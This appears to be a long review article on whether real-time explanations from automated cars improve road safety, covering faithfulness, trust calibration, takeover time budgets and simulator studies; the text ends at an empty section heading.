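# Real-time explanations of self-driving decisions and their effect on road safety

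## What a driving explanation is and who receives it

A real-time explanation is a statement of why an automated car is acting as it is, given while or just before it acts. Some cars display or speak one when they brake, turn or stop. It may be a box drawn around a pedestrian, a label of two or three words, or a full sentence. Researchers took up the subject in earnest once neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules, had taken over much of the driving. These networks use very large numbers of internal values, and nobody can read a reason directly from them. Much of the early interest was in winning public acceptance. Far fewer people have studied whether explanations also make roads safer.

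*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes a small incident involving a test car from the robotaxi company Motional. The car, which was driving itself with a trained safety driver aboard, stopped beside a traffic cone. Its display read "Approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no stopped vehicle.

The label "stopped vehicle" misdescribed the cone on the road but accurately reported why the software stopped the car. The planner, the part of the driving software that chooses the path and speed, had based its stop on that category. Whether the label is helpful depends on who reads it. A safety driver learns that a cone can trigger the response meant for a parked car, and can expect another stop at the next cone. A passenger sees a label that is plainly wrong and may think less of the car.

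If the display had read "Keeping clear of road works", most people would have accepted it. That explanation would have been plausible, meaning that it sounds right to a person, but it would have misreported what the software did. A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the decision. Zablocki (2025), in *Explaining vision-based driving models*, a talk from the car-parts supplier Valeo, similarly calls an explanation interpretable if humans can understand it and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's processing. An explanation can have either property without the other, and a person in the car can judge only whether it sounds right.

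### Who has to watch the road

How a person can use an explanation depends on their role in the car. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (anywhere a human could drive), which determine who must watch the road. At Level 2, the software handles steering and speed together, but the driver must still watch for hazards and correct the software without being prompted. At Level 3, the software does all the driving within set conditions, and the person may look away but must resume control, called a takeover, when the car requests it. At Levels 4 and 5, the software also handles its own failures, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder, and everyone inside is a passenger.

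| Person | Where | Duty to watch the road | Possible use for an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver | Levels 1 and 2 | Constant | Noticing early that the software has misread the scene |
| Driver on call | Level 3 | None until the car requests a takeover or something evidently breaks | Grasping within seconds what the car could not handle |
| Passenger | Levels 4 and 5 | None | Reassurance, or a reason to demand a stop |
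| Remote assistant | Driverless cars at Levels 4 and 5 | None; gives advice when the car is stuck | Working out why the car has stopped |
| Safety driver | Prototypes on test | Constant | Predicting the next error and recording it for engineers |

The system's design determines these roles, whatever people do in practice. Under SAE International's scheme, someone who falls asleep at the wheel of a car with its Level 3 system engaged is still the person on call to take over. A prototype built for Level 4 stays at Level 4 while a safety driver supervises it, although that person's work looks much like a Level 2 driver's. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) uses the term "in-vehicle fallback test driver" for this job, and others prefer "safety operator". A person's role can also change during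 a trip. With a Level 4 motorway feature, the person behind the wheel is a passenger until the exit and a driver after it.

The automation levels don't cover displays that only inform or warn, because these displays do none of the driving and don't change the driver's role. A Level 2 car that explains its decisions well in real time is therefore still a Level 2 car, and a driver who reads the explanations instead of watching the road is neglecting their responsibility to supervise the car.

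The remote assistant, the least familiar recipient in the table, sits elsewhere and gives the car advice or a new path but does not steer it. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. The assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. A label showing what the software had taken the bag for would help the assistant by revealing the software's mistake.

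Some people who use explanations are not there when the car makes its decision. The systematic review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists developers, who can use explanations to find and debug malfunctions, alongside users, who can use them to match their trust to what the car can do. An engineer can spend a week studying an explanation that is faithful to the system's reasoning but hard to understand, while a driver who may have to take over has only a few seconds.

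In *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) sort explanations by how soon they are needed. They want feedback on a sudden obstacle within milliseconds, but allow seconds for reporting a pedestrian or preparing a takeover, minutes for explaining a change of route, and years for analysis after a trip. Nobody can read a sentence in milliseconds, so a written reason for an emergency stop will usually reach the person after the stop.

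### How software produces a reason

Driving software comes in two broad designs, which differ in how much an engineer can inspect. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) describes a modular design with separate parts for perceiving the scene, locating the car, planning and control. An engineer can trace an odd stop to, say, a false detection, but errors in one part also carry into later parts and add up. An end-to-end design replaces these parts with one learned system that turns sensor data into driving commands, which removes most of the points an engineer could inspect. The planning stage typically produces a trajectory, which is the car's planned path and timing over the next few seconds. A vision-language-action model is a newer kind of network that takes in camera images, can produce text about the scene, and outputs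 a trajectory.

The simplest explanations are feature-based: they identify the inputs or concepts behind a decision and leave the person to work out the connection. A heat map colours the parts of the camera image that most influenced the decision, and a box or highlight does the same for a single object. A label such as "close to cyclist" names a concept. A sentence can state the connection ("slowing because the light is red"), and some systems also answer typed questions about what the car is doing.

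A less direct form, the counterfactual explanation, shows what would have had to differ for the software to decide otherwise. To explain why the car cannot move left, for example, it might show an edited photograph in which the left lane is free. Zablocki reports a test in which 20 people without explanations correctly predicted 52% of an image classifier's decisions, against 70% for 20 people who saw counterfactuals. The classifier also had a deliberately planted flaw that made obstacles on both sides of the road affect whether it classified a right turn as possible. Nobody without explanations noticed the flaw, but 65% of those who saw counterfactuals did. The groups were small and the task used still images, but the result shows how a faithful explanation can expose a fault. Counterfactuals of this kind are useful to developers testing the software, but people in a moving car don't have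 time to compare edited photographs.

An explanation's faithfulness depends more on how the software produces it than on the form it takes. In the arrangement least connected to the driving system, a second model takes the same video and the driving commands as input and generates a reason after the fact. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, call these explanations rationalizations. They built both rationalizations and "introspective" explanations, which draw on the driving system's internal state, to compare the two.

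Their driving network divides each camera image into regions and gives region *i* at time *t* a weight α, with the weights adding up to one. It multiplies the features of each region by the weight, sums the results, and computes acceleration and change of course from the sum. A region with zero weight therefore drops out of that sum. The sentence-writing network can reuse these weights directly. Alternatively it can have weights of its own, and training then adds a penalty for straying from the driving network's:

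$$\mathcal{L}_a = \lambda_a \sum_t \sum_i \alpha^{c}_{t,i}\left(\log \alpha^{c}_{t,i} - \log \alpha^{j}_{t,i}\right)$$

Here *c* marks the driving network (the controller), *j* marks the sentence generator (the justifier), and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The penalty is zero when the two sets of weights match and grows when the justifier gives little weight to regions that the controller weighted heavily. Kim and colleagues leave the penalty out for rationalizations.

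This arrangement produces the explanation alongside the decision and ties the sentence to the right part of the picture, but it does not ensure that the sentence gives the right reason. For example, both networks could weight the same junction heavily while the sentence mentions the red light and the braking depends on the car in front. Zablocki is therefore stricter than Kim and colleagues. He rates driving models that explain themselves in language as highly interpretable but not faithful, and he also marks heat maps as not faithful.

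An explanation is tied most closely to a decision when the system has to use the explanation to make the decision. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, CW-Net, the system that produced the labels in the traffic-cone incident, does this by forcing the last stage of the planner to use the labelled concepts. Many vision-language-action models, including NVIDIA's Alpamayo, appear to do something similar when they write a reasoning trace, a text stating why the car should act, before or alongside the trajectory. But writing the trace first doesn't guarantee that the model uses it to choose the trajectory. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey by NVIDIA researchers, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that a trace may look like reasoning even when a separate part of the system produced the action.

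They also point out why words are a poor fit for driving. "Trash bin" and "stalled car" mean very different things, yet a self-driving car has to avoid both in the same way. The cone that registered as a stopped vehicle is an example. The confusion may matter little when the car is choosing a speed, and it becomes obvious only when a person reads the category on a screen.

### From heat maps to reasoning traces

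Neural networks were driving vehicles about three decades before researchers began to explain their decisions. The first was ALVINN, which in 1988 used camera images and a laser range finder to produce control commands for following a road. By 2017, researchers were laying heat maps over the images from end-to-end systems to see which pixels influenced the steering. The maps were easy to compute, but interpreting them still took an expert.

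Systems that explain driving in sentences needed examples to learn from, and Kim and colleagues supplied them in 2018 with the Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation dataset (BDD-X). It covers more than 77 hours of human driving in 6,984 dashcam videos. Each of its more than 26,000 actions is paired with a description ("The car slows down") and a justification ("because it is about to merge with the busy highway"). Paid online annotators who knew US driving rules watched the videos, which they could pause and rewind, and imagined themselves as driving instructors as they wrote down what the driver was doing and why. Models trained on BDD-X therefore learn from observers' explanations of what human drivers did.

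So the reference answers in BDD-X are an onlooker's reasons for another person's driving. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations are often rationalizations and that no one can obtain a human account of what a driving network was "thinking". They report that linking the two networks' weights generally improved the explanations, but this means the sentences came closer to what the annotators wrote, which is a measure of plausibility. *X-Blocks* (2026), a study of the language of driving explanations, still uses the dataset and describes it as a benchmark for the field.

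*Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023) introduced 9.5 hours of recorded driving in London with live spoken commentary by the driver, although the resulting explanations use only 34 different words. The same year, the British company Wayve presented LINGO-1, which produces a running text commentary on a car's actions.

Work on reasoning models has since grown quickly, and Tang and colleagues, who cover 171 papers, find that growth accelerated after 2025. Readable text is still the most common form of intermediate reasoning, but developers are moving away from it to gain speed. In one comparison they cite, a model that wrote out its reasoning took 6.58 seconds, while one that kept it in compressed internal states took 4.46 seconds and scored slightly higher on a driving benchmark (88.84 against 88.29). Even 4.46 seconds is a long time in a moving car. If compressed reasoning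 becomes the norm, there may be no trace for a person to read unless developers add one back.

### Safety outcomes and attitudes

A safety outcome is an event on a real or simulated road: a crash, a near miss, or a takeover that a person handles well or badly. Reaction time is the easiest part of a takeover to measure, but how well the person takes over matters more. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel cite an experiment by Huang and Pitts that compared warnings given 4 and 7 seconds ahead. People reacted faster to the 4-second warning but took over worse, so measuring reaction time alone would have favoured the wrong design.

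Most research on driving explanations measures attitudes. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) measures comfort, reliance, satisfaction and driving confidence. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) uses a typical method. After each video of an automated drive, participants rated from 0 to 10 how comfortable they would feel relying on the car, said whether they would rather take control, and rated their confidence in its driving. The driving was always good and did not vary between conditions. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the explanations, but participants' answers could not have caused or prevented a collision.

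Two other measures are more closely related to safety. A person's mental model is their idea of how the car works, which they use to predict what it will do next. Researchers can test it by asking for predictions and checking them. Situation awareness means knowing what is around the car, what it means and what is about to happen. A driver who scores well on both is better prepared to step in, but may still do so too late.

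An explanation that raises a driver's trust in the car can make driving safer or less safe. If the car is more reliable than the driver believes, the explanation may prevent a needless and risky takeover. If the car is less reliable than the driver believes, the explanation adds to over-trust, which means relying on the car more than its reliability warrants, and the driver watches the road less when watching is most needed. A trust questionnaire would not distinguish the two cases, because both drivers would give the same answer.

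## How an explanation could prevent or cause a crash

A real-time explanation can make driving safer or more dangerous only by changing what a person does. In either case, the person has to see or hear the explanation, and it has to change how they use their hands or feet.

### From the display to the pedals

Suppose the safety driver has learned from the label in the traffic-cone incident to expect another stop at the next cone. Ten minutes later, the car nears one with a van close behind. The driver has a foot ready and overrides the brakes in time to keep the van from hitting the car. The label helped prevent the crash by correcting the driver's mental model, which let the driver foresee the failure and intervene. An explanation could also help during the event it describes, if the driver sees that the stated reason doesn't match the road and intervenes at once.

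An explanation could also lead to a crash, in at least four ways:

- The driver looks down to read it and misses a child stepping off the kerb.
- It appears too late to act on, and a driver who has learned to wait for it has let the moment pass.
- The car is slowing correctly, but the wording alarms the driver, who grabs the wheel and swerves into the next lane.
- The car is about to pull out in front of a motorcycle, the display reads "Road clear", and the driver relaxes.

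The same explanation can help one driver and hinder another. Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in Automated Driving*, give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian about to cross. The explanation may be critical for a driver who has missed the pedestrian, but a driver who has already seen the pedestrian gains nothing from it and has one more thing to process. They propose tracking the driver's gaze and explaining only what the driver seems to have overlooked, but leave connecting gaze tracking to explanations for future research.

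### What older automation taught

Psychologists who studied factories and cockpits described most of these problems decades ago. Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at this job because even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour, and manual skills fade without practice. An operator who must act quickly also has very little information, because it takes time to work out what the process is doing. Some plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over the controls so that they could do this.

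Bainbridge's argument suggests that an explanation is only a limited remedy for that last problem, even though it gives the driver part of the picture. A computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, only whether its decisions look acceptable. She writes that if operators must follow the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even where that is less efficient. Adding an explanatory sentence to the output of a large driving network does not meet this condition. She concludes that only a reliable automatic response can handle failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning. The car therefore has to brake by itself when a child runs out from between parked cars.

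Checking an explanation also takes effort. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. A conscientious driver who compares every explanation with the road could perform worse for the same reason.

Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness, quoted in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), treats perception, comprehension and projection as successive levels. A box around a cyclist helps a driver perceive the scene, and "slowing for cyclist" helps the driver comprehend it, but to intervene in time the driver must also project what will happen next. Many driving explanations give a reason for the car's present action without indicating its next one.

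Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, argues that as automation does more and becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to notice critical information and less able to take over. They may not realise this, since an analysis of 37 studies that she cites found very little correlation between how aware people were and how aware they felt. In a study of Tesla drivers that she also cites, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent. A driver's statement that explanations keep them well informed is therefore weak evidence that the explanations do so.

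Endsley wants AI systems to explain themselves, mainly so that people can build better mental models of them. For real-time decisions, she prefers a display that shows what the system perceives, what it will do next and how well it is handling the situation, because people have no time to work through complex explanations. The National Academies report takes a similar view of fast-moving situations, but notes that some researchers think people under pressure lack the attention even for a live display and should learn about the system beforehand or afterwards.

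On this account, it is more plausible that an explanation helps a driver learn from one cone and prepare for the next than that it prevents a crash during a single event. Such learning also favours safety drivers, because they spend whole shifts with the same software. But drivers can also learn the wrong things. Endsley cites research in which people formed highly inaccurate mental models of AI systems and resisted correction.

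### Trust that fits the car

False reassurance and needless takeovers are both errors of trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. They define misuse as relying on automation beyond what it can do, and disuse as rejecting automation that would have helped. They give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of misuse. After its navigation system malfunctioned, the ship drifted off course for 24 hours without the crew intervening, and ran aground.

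Lee and See use three terms to describe how well a person's trust fits a system's capability. Calibration is whether the overall level of trust matches what the system can do. Resolution is whether trust changes enough when capability changes. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or only to the system as a whole. Explanations could plausibly improve specificity the most, by teaching a driver to trust a car near cyclists but not near cones. The driver could then watch closely when it matters without distrusting the car all day.

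Some evidence from outside driving suggests that explanations can help people catch a machine's mistakes. The National Academies report describes an experiment by Mercado and colleagues with people who used an intelligent software agent. When the display added the agent's reasoning, correct use of the agent rose by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding the agent's uncertainty raised correct use by only another 2%, but correct rejection by another 14%. Correct rejection is closer to catching a car's mistake, so a display that also shows uncertainty may help a supervising driver more than one that only gives reasons.

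The way information is presented can also affect how much people trust it. Lee and See cite research in which pilots became more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. Endsley argues that fluent language removes the cues people normally use to judge reliability, such as conflicting data or an obvious gap. The National Academies committee warns that explanations can produce over-reliance even when they contain nothing meaningful or new. A fluent explanation on a dashboard may therefore raise trust regardless of how reliable the car is. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

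### The case for explanations as a safety measure

Atakishiyev and colleagues give the fullest argument that explanations make automated driving safer. Their survey of end-to-end driving presents three case studies.

The first argument is that live monitoring could prevent a crash by letting people intervene quickly. A display tells the people in the car what the car is doing and why, and they can stop it with an emergency button if the reason looks wrong. The supporting evidence is earlier work on how to present driving information in more and less critical situations. That work studied users' experience and did not count how often they intervened.

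In another case, researchers from the security company McAfee put a black sticker on a 35 mph speed sign. A Tesla read it as 85 mph, showed that figure on its display and accelerated. Atakishiyev and colleagues argue that a message such as "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" might prompt someone to intervene. Unlike the misreading, the intervention is a conjecture, and it depends on what the person already knows. Someone who saw the sign would realise that 85 was absurd, but someone who missed it might take the same faithful explanation as a good reason for speeding up.

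The remaining case, the "Molly problem", concerns an empty self-driving car that hits a girl with no witnesses. Investigators would want a record of what the software detected and why it acted as it did. In a survey of 296 people, 97% expected the software to be aware of the collision and 94% expected it to stop the car. A good record might help engineers prevent later crashes, but nobody was in the car to act on an explanation before the collision.

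Atakishiyev and colleagues also ran a small test. They showed six driving clips, each 4 to 12 seconds long, to Video-LLaVA, a general model that answers questions about video. It answered ordinary questions about three clips correctly and failed on the other three:

- It described a red traffic light in a scene that had no traffic light.
- Asked why a car was turning left, it invented an oncoming vehicle, although the car was turning right.
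- Asked about a car that drove through a red light, it answered that the light had turned green.

The last answer is the most worrying because it gives a good reason for a dangerous action. The test shows that such errors happen but not how often, because Atakishiyev and colleagues chose the scenes and questions deliberately. The three successes used recordings of real roads and the three failures used simulated ones, so the tricky questions may not be the only cause of the failures. Video-LLaVA was not driving any of the cars, and no person had to decide whether to intervene.

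Their other empirical example comes from Cui and colleagues, who calculated how much each of five inputs influenced a program that followed another car. The car's own speed, the gap between the cars and the speed of the car ahead mattered most. A developer could use this result to simplify the program, but the calculation did not involve drivers. The user study in *Development of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Autonomous Vehicles* (Atakishiyev, 2024) asked people to judge whether explanations were correct and to say how safe and comfortable they would feel. Neither study tested the central claim that someone in the car will read an explanation and prevent a crash, so that claim is supported only by argument.

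For a car that runs a red light, Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest an explanation that the car should have stopped. But software that can recognise the red light well enough to generate that explanation could have used the same information to brake. Bainbridge made this point about displays of correct values in 1983, arguing that if the computer can generate them, it can do the monitoring too. A real-time explanation is most useful to a person who can see something that the software has missed.

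### A time budget

At 50 km/h, a car covers about 28 metres during a two-second glance at a screen. The driver then has to find the relevant part of the road again. Claims Journal's *In-Vehicle Two Second Glance Increases Driving Risk* (2015) reports that researchers at the insurer Liberty Mutual found that drivers needed time to readjust even after glances this short.

The table adds the remaining steps. The times are illustrative assumptions, and the braking figure assumes a hard stop on a dry road.

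| Step | Assumption | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the explanation | 2 s | 28 m | 61 m |
| Look up and find the hazard | 1 s | 14 m | 31 m |
| Decide to intervene | 1 s | 14 m | 31 m |
| Move a foot to the brake | 0.5 s | 7 m | 15 m |
| Brake to a stop | 8 m/s² | 12 m | 58 m |
| Total | | 75 m | 196 m |

A driver who was already looking at the hazard would skip the first two steps and stop within about 33 metres at 50 km/h. Reading the explanation therefore delays the stop by three seconds, or 42 metres. The explanation helps only if it appears more than three seconds before the driver would otherwise have noticed the hazard, or if the driver would not have noticed it at all.

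That condition is hard to meet because a planned trajectory covers only the next few seconds. With these figures, the driver needs 4.5 seconds to reach the brake, and by then the car may have carried out most of the plan.

Drivers can hear an explanation without looking away from the road. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, an analysis of 129 studies, found that people took over sooner after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual request. But a ten-word sentence spoken at 150 words a minute lasts four seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 56 metres. A tone followed by two or three words would leave more time to act.

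Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that individual takeovers may be much slower than average, and that collisions occur among these outliers. A time budget that suits the typical driver may therefore be too short for slower ones.

### How much false reassurance is too much

Even explanations that arrive in time can do harm if too many of them reassure falsely. An illustrative calculation shows how many would be too many. Suppose supervising drivers catch 60% of the car's dangerous plans without explanations. They catch 90% when an explanation exposes the fault, and 30% when it makes the plan sound safe. If *q* is the share of dangerous plans that come with false reassurance, and all the others come with an explanation that exposes the fault, drivers catch

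$$C(q) = 0.9(1-q) + 0.3q = 0.9 - 0.6q$$

With no false reassurance they catch 90%. At *q* = 0.5 they catch 60%, the same as with no explanations, and beyond that point they would do better with the display switched off. In general, the break-even share is

$$q^{*} = \frac{c_e - c_0}{c_e - c_r}$$

where *c₀* is the catch rate without explanations, *c_e* the rate when the explanation exposes the fault and *c_r* the rate when it reassures falsely. The result moves a good deal when one of these changes:

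| Case | Unaided | Fault exposed | False reassurance | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 60% | 90% | 30% | 50% |
| More watchful driver | 80% | 90% | 30% | 17% |
| Less watchful driver | 40% | 90% | 30% | 83% |
| Explanation less useful | 60% | 70% | 30% | 25% |
| Reassurance more persuasive | 60% | 90% | 10% | 38% |
| Reassurance less persuasive | 60% | 90% | 50% | 75% |

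Explanations can help watchful drivers the least and harm them the most. Drivers who already catch 80% of the car's dangerous plans will catch fewer with explanations if more than about one in six explanations are falsely reassuring.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to *q*. If ten of 10,000 explained plans are dangerous, and five of those ten come with false reassurance while every other explanation is sound, the explanations are 99.95% accurate but have no benefit. Errors may well cluster like this, because a camera system that misses a motorcycle can produce both a dangerous plan and the words "Road clear". Those words might even accurately describe why the software acted as it did, if it acted as though the road were clear. They would reveal the fault to a driver who was looking at the motorcycle, but a driver who wasn't would be falsely reassured.

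Explanations can also do harm by prompting needless interventions. Let *q* be 20%, so that drivers catch 78% of dangerous plans instead of 60%. Over the same 10,000 plans, they catch 1.8 more dangerous plans. Suppose alarming or confusing explanations also make drivers interfere with one in every 200 safe plans that they would otherwise have left alone, which adds about 50 needless interventions. The explanations reduce harm overall only if a needless intervention does, on average, less than 3.6% of the harm of a dangerous plan that nobody catches. A light touch on the brake on an empty road probably does less harm than that, but a swerve on a busy motorway may do more.

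As the software improves, the balance between crashes prevented and crashes caused gets worse. If one plan in 10,000 is dangerous instead of ten, the limit falls from 3.6% to 0.36%. An explanation that helps the safety driver of an unreliable prototype could therefore make a more reliable car less safe, unless it appears less often or becomes less likely to provoke needless intervention. But if explanations teach drivers why the car slows at certain junctions, needless interventions should fall, and the explanations would reduce crashes from both dangerous plans and needless interventions.

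### Conditions that researchers can measure

An explanation has to be faithful to the software's actual reason for its plan, especially when the plan is dangerous. Researchers can test this by changing the stated cause, for instance by removing the pedestrian it cites, and checking whether the plan changes. They should report results for dangerous plans separately, because averaging them with ordinary driving would hide failures in these cases. They also need to count how often a faithful explanation repeats the software's mistake.

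To help prevent a crash, an explanation must appear early enough for the driver to intervene. The useful measurement is the time between when the explanation appears and the last moment an intervention would still work. That interval must be long enough for drivers who react slowly as well as average ones.

An explanation has to be understandable at a glance or by ear. People judge their own awareness badly, so asking them whether an explanation was clear is not enough. A better test is to show them the explanation for a second or two, ask what the car will do next, and then measure how long they take to find the hazard on the road.

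To prevent a crash, an explanation also has to reach someone able to act. A supervising driver has pedals and a steering wheel but may lack recent practice, while a robotaxi passenger may have only a stop button. A passenger with no controls couldn't prevent a crash even if they understood why it was about to happen. For people who can intervene, researchers can count how many of the car's dangerous plans they stop and how many safe ones they disrupt, with and without explanations.

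## Simulator experiments with correct explanations

In a driving simulator, researchers can stage the same emergency for everyone and compare people who receive an explanation with people who don't. They usually script both the event and the message, so the explanation is correct. They can therefore set aside the question of faithfulness and test whether people who know the true reason for the car's action drive, watch the road or take over better. Few experiments have measured this directly.

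### Driving with an automatic brake

One of the earliest experiments did measure driving. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, put 64 students in a cut-down Ford Mustang facing three large screens. The students drove a 12 km course themselves for about half an hour, but the car braked automatically when something such as debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared. About a second before it braked, three of the four groups heard a voice message:

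- "Car is braking" described the action.
- "Obstacle ahead" gave the reason.
- "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" gave both.

The fourth group heard nothing. Koo and colleagues compared the groups on collisions, speeding, red lights, missed stop signs, driving time and how often the car ran over the edge of the road. The groups differed significantly only in how often they ran over the edge. Drivers who heard only the action did so 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. Hearing the reason made no difference for drivers who did not hear the action.

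Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they became passive even about steering, which was still their job. This is a guess, because the experiment did not measure how responsible drivers felt.

The gap between the two groups is large, at about 1.3 standard deviations, but the evidence for it is weak. Based on the published test statistic, chance alone would produce such a result about 1.1% of the time, while a standard correction for testing six measures would require less than 0.8%. Koo and colleagues also do not report a direct comparison of the combined message with silence, so the experiment does not establish that a car that explains its braking is safer than one that brakes without any message.

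The experiment also does not rule out an effect of explanations on collisions. With 16 people in each group, a comparison between two groups will often miss a difference smaller than about one standard deviation.

The combined message can't have given drivers much advance warning. At 150 words a minute, its seven words take 2.8 seconds to say, so the car was already braking by the time drivers heard the reason. If the message helped, it probably did so by helping drivers understand the braking as it happened or by preparing them for the next time.

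### Trust and the timing of the message

The same experiment shows that drivers can think better of a car without driving better. Drivers who heard a reason rated the car 24.3 on an index of four qualities, including "helpful" and "reliable", compared with 21.4 for drivers who heard none, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. But drivers who heard only "Obstacle ahead" ran over the road edge about as often as those who heard no message.

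Koo and colleagues also concluded that the combined message, which was associated with the best driving, made people feel worst. That would be an awkward trade-off for designers, but the published numbers are hard to interpret. In the paper's description of its method, higher scores mean more positive feelings, yet the group described as least positive has the higher score (15.57 against 11.75).

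Later work looked more closely at when the explanation arrives. Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, had 32 people ride in a simulated Level 4 car. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, and each drive included three unexpected events, such as a police car approaching or a sudden change of route. The drives differed in what the person heard:

| Drive | Timing | Example |
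|---|---|---|
| No explanation | | |
| Explanation before | 7 seconds before the car acted | "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." |
| Explanation after | Within 1 second after the car acted | "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes." |
| Request for permission | Explanation first, then a request 7 seconds later | "Unclear lane lines, reroute?" |

People trusted the car significantly more when the explanation came before the action than in any of the other three drives. Differences between the drives accounted for about 13% of the variation in trust once individual differences were set aside. When Du and colleagues averaged the early and late explanations together, trust was no higher than with no explanation. Anxiety did not change significantly.

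When the car asked permission, people had more control, but their trust ratings did not rise, and they judged the car less intelligent than when it just announced its plan. But when they ranked the four drives directly, they placed the permission drive above the drives with late or no explanations. How much people appeared to trust the car therefore depended partly on how the researchers asked.

There are two reasons for caution about the benefit of early explanations. First, Du and colleagues list different events for each drive, and the drive with late explanations included an abruptly stopped truck, which might have lowered trust by itself. Second, a script can provide a generous seven-second warning because the researcher knows what will happen, but a real car may not plan that far ahead.

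More importantly for safety, Du and colleagues told the participants not to take control, and none did. The experiment shows that early explanations can make passengers trust a competent car more, but it couldn't test whether the extra trust would make a supervising driver slower to intervene.

Du and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Körber and colleagues in which the explanation came after the person had taken over. Forty people, half of whom received explanations, went through three takeovers, some with more obvious causes than others. Those who received explanations felt that they understood the system and the takeovers better, but they did not trust the car more. After a takeover caused by roadworks, their trust fell, while the other group's stayed the same. Learning that the car could not handle ordinary roadworks may have given them a more accurate idea of its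 limits, in which case the fall in trust was useful.

The effect also seems to depend on how dangerous the situation feels. *Visualizing imperfect situation detection and prediction in automated vehicles* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Ha and colleagues with four driving scenarios. In low-risk situations, people trusted the car most when the explanation explicitly named the vehicle as the one that had acted, but in high-risk situations they trusted it most with no explanation.

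According to Jansen and colleagues, showing people the car's planned path reduced their trust in a 2022 experiment by Colley and colleagues and increased it in a 2024 one. Both results could be reasonable if the path looked doubtful in the 2022 scenes and sensible in the 2024 ones, but neither shows whether people trusted the car as much as it deserved.

### Situation awareness

Explanations have a clearer effect on what people know about the scene. In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022) showed 340 US drivers, recruited online, six simulated drives of 30 to 45 seconds each. In one drive, the car stopped abruptly and then a pedestrian crossed from behind a bus.

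The explanations followed Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, and each level added to the one before. For the pedestrian scene, they were:

- perception: "Running pedestrian detected"
- comprehension: "Pedestrian has an intention to cross the street"
- projection: "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian"

Some groups read the explanation, and others read it while hearing it in a synthetic voice. A seventh group received no explanation. Avetisyan and colleagues paused each video before the outcome and asked one question about each level of awareness, for a maximum of 18 points across the six drives.

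All three kinds of explanation raised the scores significantly. The presence and level of an explanation accounted for about 25% of the variation in scores, which is a large effect. Adding speech to the text also helped, but accounted for less than 1% of the variation. The three levels did not differ significantly, which is unexpected under Endsley's account of them. Naming the pedestrian worked about as well as also stating the pedestrian's intention and the risk.

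The test may explain both the large effect and the lack of difference between levels. One correct answer in the training video was "Pedestrian's intention to cross the street", almost word for word the explanation that accompanied a later video. If the other questions were similar, participants could have scored well by remembering the caption, without spotting the pedestrian on the road. They also had no other task and could watch the whole drive, unlike a Level 3 driver who looks up from an email.

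A different experiment found no such gain. In *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021) tested eight ways of adding information to a takeover request, plus a version with none, on 225 people online. Participants rated the informative versions higher, but abstract information did not improve their objectively measured situation awareness. With about 25 people per version, the experiment was less likely than Avetisyan and colleagues' to detect a modest effect. Still, a designer relying on questionnaires would not notice if a display that people rated highly left their knowledge of the road unchanged.

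Jansen and colleagues measured only how aware people thought they were. Their website marked detected objects in street videos and showed predictions of whether each pedestrian would cross. In the first study, 76 people watched prepared videos. In the second, 22 people uploaded videos of scenes they thought would be hard for an automated car, mostly large intersections or streets with pedestrians and cyclists. Self-rated situation awareness rose in the second study, but trust did not change significantly in either. As Jansen and colleagues acknowledge, their questionnaire partly measures how much information people feel they have received, so a screen with more information should score higher.

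Omeiza and colleagues found that explanations of why something happened made people better at predicting the car's next action and what other road users would do. This may be the most useful result for supervision, though Jansen and colleagues mention it only briefly. The explanations did not directly increase trust, so a study that measured only trust would have missed the improvement.

### Workload, gaze and the choice of speech or text

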